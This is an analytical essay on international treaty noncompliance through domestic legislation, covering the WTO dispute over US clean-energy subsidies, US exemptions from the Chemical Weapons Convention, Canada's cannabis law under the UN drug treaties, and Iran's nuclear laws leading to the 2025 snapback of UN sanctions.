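In 2026, the US protected a law from a WTO ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The US had not disputed that the law was inconsistent with WTO rules. The law, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, offered clean energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used American materials. All their structural steel and iron had to come from the US, along with a share of their manufactured components that started at 40% and was due to rise to 55%. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on the use of domestic goods, and China filed a complaint in March 2024.

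*Into the Void* (Naidu 2026) describes the panel's ruling of 30 January 2026. The US did not contest that the bonus credits were inconsistent with the rules China cited. It argued only that the credits fell under an exception for measures that protect public morals, on the ground that Americans object to unfair competition. The panel rejected this argument. The ministers and senators whose statements it examined had spoken of jobs, energy security and supply chains, and none had presented the law in moral terms. Projects that used foreign steel still received the basic credit, which is hard to reconcile with a moral objection. The US confirmed that the bonus was not designed to encourage production in allied countries.

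Todd Tucker, a trade scholar whom Naidu quotes, thought arguments about conserving resources or protecting health would have been more plausible. In his view, the Trump administration preferred a weak defence of Biden's climate policy to a strong one. It could risk losing because it could appeal.

*WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (ARY News) reports that the panel recommended that the US withdraw the credits by 1 October 2026. USTR (2026) responded that WTO rules were "inadequate to address massive and harmful excess capacity" and that the US would keep defending its companies. The US appealed on 23 February. The next day, according to Kanth's (2026) *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal from 130 members to start filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body. Because the Appellate Body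 could not hear the appeal, the October deadline had no legal force.

With a working Appellate Body, China might have won the right to countermeasures worth more than its lost trade, because a separate agreement allows "appropriate" rather than equivalent countermeasures against prohibited subsidies. Naidu overstates the breach when she describes the credits as part of a prohibited subsidy regime worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The estimates she cites cover all the act's energy provisions, but the panel ruled only on the bonuses for American content.

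Congress did end one of the measures that China challenged, the tax credit for clean vehicles, in 2025, and China dropped that part of its complaint. But Congress acted months before the panel ruled, in a bill that dismantled much of Biden's energy policy, so the WTO case probably had little to do with that decision.

### The position at the end of 2026

On 24 November, Colombia presented the proposal to fill the seats for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members. The US refused again, saying it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019.

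WTO members promised in 2022 to restore a working dispute system by 2024. They missed that date, and a day of talks on wider reform at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In October members discussed making panel reports final, which would eliminate appeals. Brazil has proposed a smaller first step, a political commitment not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. Either would need American support to make much difference.

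Brazil also brought a new case at the November meeting. It asked for a panel on additional duties of 25% and 12.5% that the US had imposed on its exports after investigating Brazilian trade policies and alleged forced labour. The US blocked the request, but under WTO rules it cannot block a second one. If Brazil asks again and wins, the US can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Brazil would then be unable to get authorisation to retaliate, which is what led to a settlement in its earlier dispute with the US over cotton.

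## Two contrary laws that drew no penalty

In 1998 the US Congress exempted the country from parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2018 Canada legalised cannabis despite three UN drug treaties. Both laws remain in force. WTO members bring cases against one another's laws, but no government has brought one over either of these, and neither country has received a formal penalty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can punish its members, and in 2021 it took away Syria's vote.

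### Inspections that a member cannot refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which some drafters of AI treaties have used as a model, took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they do. An Executive Council of 41 members handles compliance, and all the members meet as the Conference of the States Parties.

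Most inspections are routine. Governments declare their weapons sites and the commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit them. Any member with some evidence of a violation can also request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2001 assessment of the treaty's first four years, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That means 31 of the 41 members, so a suspected violator would need many allies to block an inspection.

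Once the OPCW has authorised the inspection, the state has no right to refuse it, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The state can only use managed access, negotiating what the inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The US itself had proposed inspections with no right of refusal. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* (1999) recounts how George Bush, then vice-president, went to Geneva in 1984 to present a draft treaty that allowed them at any time and place.

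### What Congress wrote into American law

The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed. It attached 28 conditions and declared them binding on the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). Under Condition 18, no sample that inspectors collected in the US could be sent to a foreign laboratory, and President Clinton certified that none would be (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 105-77*). The US had therefore promised its own legislature, before joining the convention, that it would deny inspectors something the treaty allows them.

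The implementing act followed in October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. The act repeated the ban on exporting samples, which is now in section 6724 of title 22 of the U.S. Code. Under the convention's Verification Annex, inspectors must analyse samples on the spot where possible, but may send them to OPCW-approved laboratories if they think it necessary. The American law allows this only if the laboratory is in the US.

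The act also lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility, under section 6727 of the U.S. Code, after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention has no such exception. The act's wording covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections, and the president needs to find only that a threat is possible.

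Smithson describes a further exemption, under which commercial plants need not declare mixtures with a low concentration of certain controlled chemicals. American officials and industry had informally agreed with other governments that "low" meant less than 30%, but Congress raised the figure to 80%.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 report, says the provisions on refusal and samples were meant to protect national security and companies' confidential information. The worry about samples has some basis, because residue from a chemical plant can reveal how a company makes its products, and the US cannot get a sample back once it is abroad. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, which Smithson wrote before the act passed, argued that the convention already protected such secrets. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies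 and the chemical industry had all accepted its inspection rules.

Inspectors carry their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory. But Smithson argued that when they did, the laboratory's results could determine whether a country had cheated, because the field instruments had limited capabilities and an incomplete database of chemicals. Some American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to analyse samples inside the US. Smithson thought other governments would distrust an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would distrust a suspected cheater's tests on its own samples.

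The president's power to refuse inspections may not breach the treaty until a president uses it. The ban on sending samples abroad is mandatory, but it too takes effect only when inspectors ask to send one. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service likewise said only that refusing an inspection could put the US in noncompliance. Even so, Congress legislated in advance for a breach, and the convention's rules against reservations left no lawful way to join on those terms. A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty while excluding one of its provisions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate claimed a right to make reservations despite these rules but did not use it in 1997.

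The act also requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, before a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent. This requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention, which lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it grants access.

### Protests, but no case

The OPCW's first head, José Bustani, told *The New York Times* in May 1998 that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the convention's implementation. During that month's debate, Senator Joseph Biden called the sample ban a huge loophole for violators. The Clinton administration gave an assurance that no president would ever use the refusal power, and Senator Pete Domenici replied that in that case the power "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

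The other members did pressure the US over a different failure, which was that it had not declared its chemical industry sites by the 1997 deadline. Inspectors therefore could not make routine visits to American companies, and European companies received most of the industry inspections. Tucker writes that in 1999 European states refused further industry inspections until the US complied. The US submitted its declaration in May 2000. The refusal may have made the US act sooner, although Clinton had signed the necessary executive order in June 1999 and officials were already drafting the regulations.

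European governments had an immediate reason to complain about the declaration, because their companies were bearing a burden that American companies had escaped. The refusal power and the sample ban did not put anyone at such a visible disadvantage. The Executive Council was also generally lenient. About two-thirds of members had not paid their regular dues by early 2001, and Tucker suspected that Council members would not punish non-payment because they were behind on their own dues.

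### Imitators, and an unused inspection right

Other governments did imitate how American officials behaved during inspections, which is different from copying the statute. Smithson reports that Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting how many munitions inspectors could tag and sample. India objected to weighing equipment after the US had refused to let inspectors weigh its bulk containers of chemical agent. Smithson relies partly on anonymous interviews and acknowledges that India might have learned of the American practice in several ways.

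Tucker says that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the statute's exemptions, but does not say what the steps were. Such steps are weaker evidence than an enacted law.

The refusal power has had no public test because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years. The US openly accused Iran of making chemical weapons, but Tucker suggested that it may not have requested an inspection there because it was reluctant to reveal its intelligence or feared that Iran would demand one in return. The refusal power made the problem worse, since Iran could have cited American law as a reason to refuse. Tucker therefore wanted President George W. Bush to promise not to use the power.

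But other things discouraged challenge inspections too. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a member had to exhaust every form of consultation before requesting one, although the treaty does not require this. The American exemption also does not easily explain why members did not use the procedure against Syria. Researchers had counted at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war by 2020 (Greengarden, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020), yet members investigated by other means.

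### How Syria lost its vote

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under Western pressure over poison gas attacks, and promised to declare and destroy its arsenal. In April 2020 an OPCW investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out what followed:

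1. On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind the attacks and any weapons it still had, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration.
2. On 14 October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this.
3. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

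The Conference voted 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW, well above the two-thirds it needed. No member had lost its rights since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). The vote came four years after the attacks, but only nine months after the Council's request.

The suspension was a mild penalty for gassing people. Syria remained a member, bound by all its obligations, and Syria Direct notes that the OPCW's rules do not allow expulsion. In especially grave cases the OPCW can refer the matter to the United Nations, but Russia, Syria's ally, has a veto in the Security Council. Bashar al-Assad's government never took the steps required to restore Syria's vote.

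Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began cooperating with the inspectors. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure. The members relaxed that condition in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council decide "taking into account any progress made" and declared that this set no precedent.

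The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar. The proposal had 67 sponsors and the Council acted by consensus, according to Abdulghany (2026) in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Taha (2026) reports in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* that Syria had by then amended its declaration and taken initial steps towards destroying what remained. As the EU did with Hungary's new government, members rewarded a cooperative successor government before it had finished the work.

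The procedure used against Syria applies whenever the Council has asked a member to correct a compliance problem and the member has missed the deadline, even if no weapons have been used. The Council could therefore have asked the US to amend its statute, but there is no sign that it ever did. Syria had killed people and had few allies left in the organisation, whereas the American law had harmed nobody yet and the convention's supporters badly wanted the US to stay.

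### Canada legalises cannabis

Canada's breach was plainer than the American one. The UN's 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs requires its parties to limit the production, sale and use of listed drugs, including cannabis, to medical and scientific purposes. Treaties from 1971 and 1988 add controls on the drug's active ingredient and require states to criminalize various dealings in drugs. Canada's Cannabis Act, which took effect on 17 October 2018, created a licensed market for adult recreational use. Recreational use cannot be read as a medical or scientific purpose, and the prohibited sales began the day the shops opened.

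In May 2018 the foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, acknowledged to a Senate committee that the law would contravene some of Canada's obligations under the conventions. Ministers argued that regulation would keep cannabis away from children and profits away from criminals, which would serve the treaties' wider aim of protecting health. The act kept imports and exports illegal except for medical or scientific purposes and industrial hemp. This limited the effect on other countries but did not make the domestic market lawful under the conventions.

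The International Narcotics Control Board, the expert body that monitors the drug treaties, objected before and after the law took effect. It said that legalisation was incompatible with the 1961 convention and that Canada was weakening the rules-based international order. Russia's foreign ministry also criticised Canada publicly. No government took Canada to the International Court of Justice, although the 1961 convention allows parties to refer disputes there.

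The board's one serious-sounding sanction is to recommend that other countries stop trading listed drugs with a country whose government fails to explain itself or correct a breach. But the convention permits trade only for medicine and science, so an embargo on Canada would have cut off hospitals' supply of morphine and other opioids without affecting the domestic cannabis market. The board never publicly recommended one.

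### Bolivia leaves and comes back

Bolivia had a similar conflict over coca, the raw material for cocaine and a leaf that people in the Andes have chewed for centuries. The 1961 convention required coca chewing to stop by the end of 1989, 25 years after the convention took effect. Bolivian law continued to allow it, and the 2009 constitution protected coca as part of the country's heritage.

That year the government asked the other parties to delete the ban on chewing. Eighteen of them objected, including the US and Britain, and the amendment failed. Bolivia then gave notice in June 2011 that it was leaving the convention, and left on 1 January 2012. It applied to rejoin with a reservation that allowed chewing and other traditional uses of the leaf within Bolivia, along with the cultivation they required. Bolivia remained bound to act against cocaine.

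Under the convention, a reservation of this kind stands unless a third of the parties object within twelve months. Blocking Bolivia's reservation would have taken more than 60 governments, and only 15 objected. Bolivia had rejoined the convention by early 2013, with its domestic law and treaty obligations largely reconciled. Canada, one of the 15 objectors, passed a law contrary to the same convention five years later.

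Critics of Bolivia's method reasonably worried that states could choose which treaty rules to follow by leaving and returning without the ones they disliked. The one-third rule limits this because it lets other parties reject a reservation that goes too far. They might have rejected a Canadian reservation for a whole commercial market in cannabis, since it would have removed much more of the convention than Bolivia's reservation for coca chewing did. Canada would also have needed to deal with the 1971 and 1988 treaties. To leave the 1961 convention before its shops opened, Canada had to give notice by 1 July 2017, and it did not.

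### Did toleration save these treaties or weaken them?

The argument that accommodating the US preserved the chemical weapons treaty depends on the Senate's ratification vote. A switch of eight votes would have defeated ratification, and the sample ban was part of the package that won it. According to Tucker, Clinton accepted the implementing legislation, including its refusal power, in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. With the US as a member, the convention grew from 143 members in early 2001 to 193 two decades later, and the US finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. American law already required that destruction, so the treaty was only partly responsible for it. Still, a chemical weapons ban without the US would probably have attracted fewer members and less money.

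This argument justifies admitting the US better than it justifies leaving its exemptions alone ever since. Other members could have pressed for repeal after 1998, when Washington had much to lose by leaving. The exemptions also weakened the US position against countries it suspected of cheating. But the many identical laws that were predicted are hard to find, and the failure to use challenge inspections even in Syria suggests that governments had deeper reasons to avoid them. The exemptions probably did modest damage in practice, though a president who used the power to refuse inspections during a real dispute could do much more.

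The drug treaties have survived too. Canada stayed in all three and still cooperates against trafficking in other drugs, which it might have stopped doing if the parties had tried to punish it. The parties have tolerated Canada's breach but have not changed the rule it broke. In December 2020 the UN's drug commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the 1961 convention's strictest category, but it kept the rule that limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes. The board therefore still condemns the breach, though no one expects Canada to end it.

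Malta, Luxembourg and Germany have since legalised some recreational use, but they may not have needed Canada's example, because Uruguay had passed its law in 2013 and American states had been legalising cannabis since 2012. Germany also shows that an international rule can still restrain a government when someone can enforce it. In 2022 the German government planned to license cannabis shops nationwide. It dropped the nationwide shops after talks with the European Commission, and the law that took effect in 2024 allowed home growing and non-profit clubs instead.

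## Iran's nuclear laws and the return of UN sanctions

The nuclear deal that six world powers and the EU made with Iran in 2015 specified the penalty for breaking it. UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The US abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran's parliament passed laws restricting inspections in 2020 and 2025. The sanctions returned under this procedure in September 2025, but Iran did not resume compliance. By December 2026, after two bombing campaigns by Israel and the US, inspectors had been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

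### The 2015 bargain and how it broke down

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes early, because natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20% has four. A country that reaches 20% has therefore removed about 97% of the atoms it must remove to reach weapons grade (Iran Times, 2020).

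The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015). Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. For ten years it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visit places a state has not declared. In return, the UN and the EU would lift their nuclear sanctions and the US would stop applying its own.

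The US left the deal on 8 May 2018, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The US then restored its sanctions on Iranian oil and banking and threatened foreign companies that did business in Iran. European governments stayed in the deal but could not persuade their banks and oil companies to take the risk.

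Iran kept to the limits for another year. Between May 2019 and January 2020 it announced five reductions in compliance. It exceeded the 300 kg cap, enriched uranium to 4.5% and restarted enrichment at Fordow, a plant built under a mountain. Iran argued that the deal allowed these steps, according to World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment*. Paragraph 26 of the deal does record Iran's warning that it would treat renewed US sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

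### The law of December 2020

Joe Biden won the US presidential election in November 2020, having promised to return to the deal. On 27 November, assassins killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and Iran blamed Israel. On 29 November, Iran's parliament voted 232 to 14 for a bill to expand the nuclear programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved it on 2 December.

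NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, an English translation, shows how directly the law contradicted the deal:

| Subject | 2015 deal | December 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% for 15 years | At least 120 kg of 20% uranium a year |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 of the oldest type for ten years | 1,000 second-generation machines within three months, and 1,000 of a more advanced type within a year |
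| Uranium metal, which can form a bomb's core | No production for 15 years | A metal plant open within five months |
| Additional Protocol | Iran applies it | Iran stops after two months without sanctions relief |

President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law and refused to sign it. Yeni Safak's *Parliament head declares passage of nuclear law in Iran* (2020) reports that the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, had it published anyway. According to Iran Times, Rouhani's spokesman warned that the law would make sanctions "permanent", while Qalibaf hoped that this "decisive position" would remove them. Britain, France and Germany urged Iran not to carry out the law.

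The government at first delayed implementing the law. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, complained that parliament had provided no money for the work (Esfandiari, 2020, *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law*). But Article 9 made refusing to implement the law a crime punishable by two to 25 years in prison, depending on the category. Iran began enriching to 20% on 4 January 2021.

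### Negotiators who could not promise to comply

Rouhani insisted that Iran could quickly undo every step if the US returned to the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. The law made that promise hard to keep, because when sanctions ended, the government would have to go back to parliament before it could resume compliance.

Parliament had also demanded more sanctions relief than the deal provided. Article 7 of the law applied once the other parties had "fully" removed sanctions, including those over Iran's military programmes and human rights record. The 2015 deal covered only nuclear sanctions, so restoring it in full would still not have met parliament's terms.

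The deadline was nearly impossible to meet too. The law gave the Europeans, China and Russia two months to normalize banking relations and allow unrestricted oil sales, but American sanctions were the main obstacle to both. Biden took office on 20 January, and Iran ended the extra inspections on 23 February, so his administration had less than five weeks to act.

The talks that began in Vienna that April do not support the claim that the law gave Iran leverage, although defenders of the law could argue that negotiators can refuse a concession more credibly if their parliament has forbidden it. The talks had produced no agreement by the time Rouhani left office in August, and he publicly blamed the law for depriving his government of the chance to end sanctions. He had an obvious interest in blaming his opponents, but he had also predicted the problem before the law took effect.

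### What inspectors lost from February 2021

Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear plants under its basic safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires. But they lost the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice and to carry out the monitoring that existed only under the deal, such as surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, flew to Tehran just before the cut-off and negotiated a partial workaround. Cameras would keep recording for three months, but Iran would hold the recordings and release them only if sanctions ended. Members of parliament thought even this violated their law and voted to refer Rouhani to the judiciary. The IAEA never got the recordings, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of its cameras. The agency later said it could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran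 had built.

Whether these cuts broke international law depends on which obligation they contradicted. The 2015 deal describes its measures as voluntary, and in a letter published by the United Nations (2020), the US called it a "non-binding political arrangement". Iran had never ratified the Additional Protocol. Most of the 2020 law therefore contradicted a political commitment rather than a treaty. The clearest exception is a rule attached to the safeguards agreement that requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, and the IAEA says no state can drop it unilaterally.

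Iran also went further than the statute required. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. The IAEA reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from about 2,970 kg in February 2021 to about 9,870 kg in June 2025. The 300 kg cap is equivalent to about 203 kg on the same measure. The February 2021 stock included 17.6 kg at 20%, and the June 2025 stock included 440.9 kg at 60%, which Grossi said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

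### How snapback works

The deal and Resolution 2231 together set out the steps:

1. A participant that believes another is not meeting its commitments complains to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. Any participant can then refer it to the foreign ministers, who have 15 days. Either side in the dispute can also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion within 15 days, at the same time or instead.
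3. If the dispute continues, the commission has up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A complainant that is still dissatisfied, and considers the breach "significant non-performance", can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. Within 30 days of that notice, the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
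6. If the resolution fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Without extensions, the procedure takes at most 65 days. But the participants can extend the first two periods by consensus, and they did so for years. Britain, France and Germany complained on 14 January 2020, and three weeks later the participants extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch.

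The vote in step five reverses the Council's usual rule. A normal sanctions resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so Russia or China alone could block one against Iran. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council passes a resolution to keep them lifted, and that resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Britain, France or the US can veto it alone, while Russia and China cannot stop the sanctions with a veto because no sanctions resolution is put to a vote. Under the EU's Article 7 procedure, a single ally can still block action against the accused government.

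The procedure gave Iran no comparable remedy. Iran could complain about the US, but if it took its complaint to the Security Council, the resulting penalty would be the return of sanctions on Iran. Its only useful response to American noncompliance was to reduce its own compliance.

The first attempt to use snapback failed. In August 2020 the Trump administration notified the Council, arguing that Resolution 2231 named the US as a participant and that leaving the deal could not remove its right to start the process. Thirteen of the other 14 members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council took no action. The US declared that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments ignored the declaration. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

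### The bombing and the law of July 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, mainly by failing for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, although Iran and the US were due to hold another round of nuclear talks that weekend. The US bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

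The day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 for a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into effect on 2 July. The suspension was to last until the security of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists was guaranteed and its right to enrich uranium was recognized. Inspectors left the country that week.

This law is a clearer case of legislated noncompliance than the 2020 law, because the safeguards agreement is binding and does not let a state suspend inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) states that barring inspectors from the bombed sites violates the agreement. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

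Iran also has the practical argument that an inspection report on what survived the bombing, and where, would help anyone planning another attack. The US strengthened this argument in 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. But Iran's safeguards obligations are to the IAEA, which did not take part in the bombing, and the treaty's other members still need to know where the uranium is.

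The 2025 law gave the government more discretion than the 2020 law had, because it let the Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior officials and commanders, decide whether the conditions were met. This allowed Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi to reach an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on 9 September on how to resume inspections. The Europeans had already started snapback by then, and Araghchi warned that the agreement would end if UN sanctions returned.

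### The sanctions return

Britain, France and Germany had little time left to use snapback, which would lapse when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Russia would also take over the Council's rotating presidency on 1 October. The three countries offered Iran a delay if it readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the US. On 28 August they decided Iran had not done enough and notified the Council.

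On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed it. They could not veto the return of these sanctions because the Council had to pass a resolution to keep them lifted.

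Russia, China and Iran called the result invalid. According to a 2025 letter in the United Nations digital library, snapback must begin with a complaint inside the deal's own dispute process. The three governments argued that the Europeans had not completed that process, and that they had forfeited the right to use it by failing to deliver the promised trade and keeping some EU sanctions past an agreed date in 2023.

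The Europeans have the stronger procedural argument. They had complained in January 2020, the parties had never resolved the complaint, and referral to ministers or the advisory board was optional. Paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notice from a participant that "believes" there is significant non-performance. The objection about the Europeans' own conduct is harder to dismiss, because the deal depended on each side performing. But the Europeans had stayed in the deal, and Iran's enrichment had gone far beyond anything that could compensate for lost trade.

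No court had the power to settle the disagreement. Russia and China treated the restored UN sanctions as void and Resolution 2231 as having expired in October. This reduced the sanctions' economic effect, because China buys most of Iran's oil. The EU restored its own sanctions within days, and the Iranian currency fell to a record low, but American sanctions had already closed most Western markets to Iran.

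Iran declared the Cairo agreement void and formally ended it in November, after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution. The sanctions had returned 31 days after the notice, but more than five years after the first European complaint and almost five years after the 2020 law.

### War, inspections and the NPT in 2026

Israel and the US attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the US and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the US would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides missed their 17 August deadline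 to agree on the details.

Iran's domestic law remained an obstacle during the talks. In June, US Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return. Iran's foreign ministry replied that cooperation with the IAEA would follow Iran's existing safeguards obligations and domestic laws, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Inspectors did not regain access to the bombed sites.

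The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, the first such referral in 20 years. In *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for breaching nuclear agreement*, Rowe (2026) thought meaningful action unlikely. The Western powers had already used snapback, so any new sanctions would need an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Donald Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, although they should normally check uranium enriched to 60% every month. The IAEA also reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores this uranium.

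The IAEA was more worried about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. They have never seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Under the notification rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, it would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

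Some members of parliament want to go further and leave the NPT. In September, one submitted an urgent bill to do so. According to the Egyptian site Vetogate, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that senior officials had given instructions not to leave. He thought Iran should withdraw only if it already had a nuclear weapon, since announcing an exit earlier would hurt Iran without protecting it. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman said on 23 November that parliament would quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided on one. Iran was still a party in early December. The treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its exit in 2003.

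Talks with the US had stalled by then. Trump said in November that he did not need a deal, and Araghchi said in December that Iran was willing to negotiate if the US showed it was sincere. The two countries were still exchanging occasional strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### What force achieved

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Years of sanctions had not done that. In November 2026, Trump defended the attacks as "the only answer" in the long term.

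The strikes did just as much damage to inspections. Before them, inspectors knew how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had and could check it regularly. In November 2026 the US, Britain, France and Germany themselves complained that the IAEA had been unable to track the stock for a year and a half. A few hundred kilograms of uranium in sealed containers is much easier to hide than a working enrichment plant. The attacks therefore reduced Iran's ability to produce more of this uranium but made it harder to know whether Iran was turning its existing stock into a bomb.

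The legal case for the Israeli and US attacks on Iran is weak. Countermeasures may not involve force, so a breach of safeguards could not justify bombing. Both states claimed self-defence, but IAEA head Rafael Grossi said during the June 2025 war that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. The strikes also gave Iran's parliament its reason for ending inspections.

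### Why sanctions did not restore compliance

Snapback worked as its drafters intended, allowing three governments to restore UN sanctions over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council. But it did not get inspectors back into Iran or reduce the country's stock of uranium.

One explanation is that the US broke the bargain first. Iran complied while it was receiving sanctions relief, and for a year after the US left. By 2025 most of that relief was gone, so the Europeans were threatening to take away something Iran barely had. Iran also had little reason to believe that compliance would bring lasting benefits. In the later Vienna talks, its negotiators had asked for a guarantee that no future US president would leave the deal, which Biden could not give.

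The other explanation is that Iran wanted the ability to build a bomb and used the American withdrawal as an excuse. Iran Watch's *Iran’s Efforts at Intimidation Must Not Be Rewarded* argues that Iran gave no credible peaceful reason for rushing to enrich uranium to 20%, and the civilian case for 60% is weaker still. Iran also obstructed questions about undeclared nuclear material, which it had to answer regardless of what the US did. Its parliament passed the 2020 law just after Americans elected a president who wanted to restore the deal.

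The sequence of events favours the first explanation for why the breaches began. Iran's intentions better explain how far the breaches went, because a government seeking only to regain trade did not need enough 60% enriched uranium for ten bombs. But Iran's leaders did not all want the same thing. Rouhani's government tried to preserve a route back to the deal, and the 2020 law gave his opponents a way to block that route. When sanctions returned in 2025, Rouhani had been out of office for four years, so they could not strengthen his side.

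## Russia, North Korea and the use of the exit

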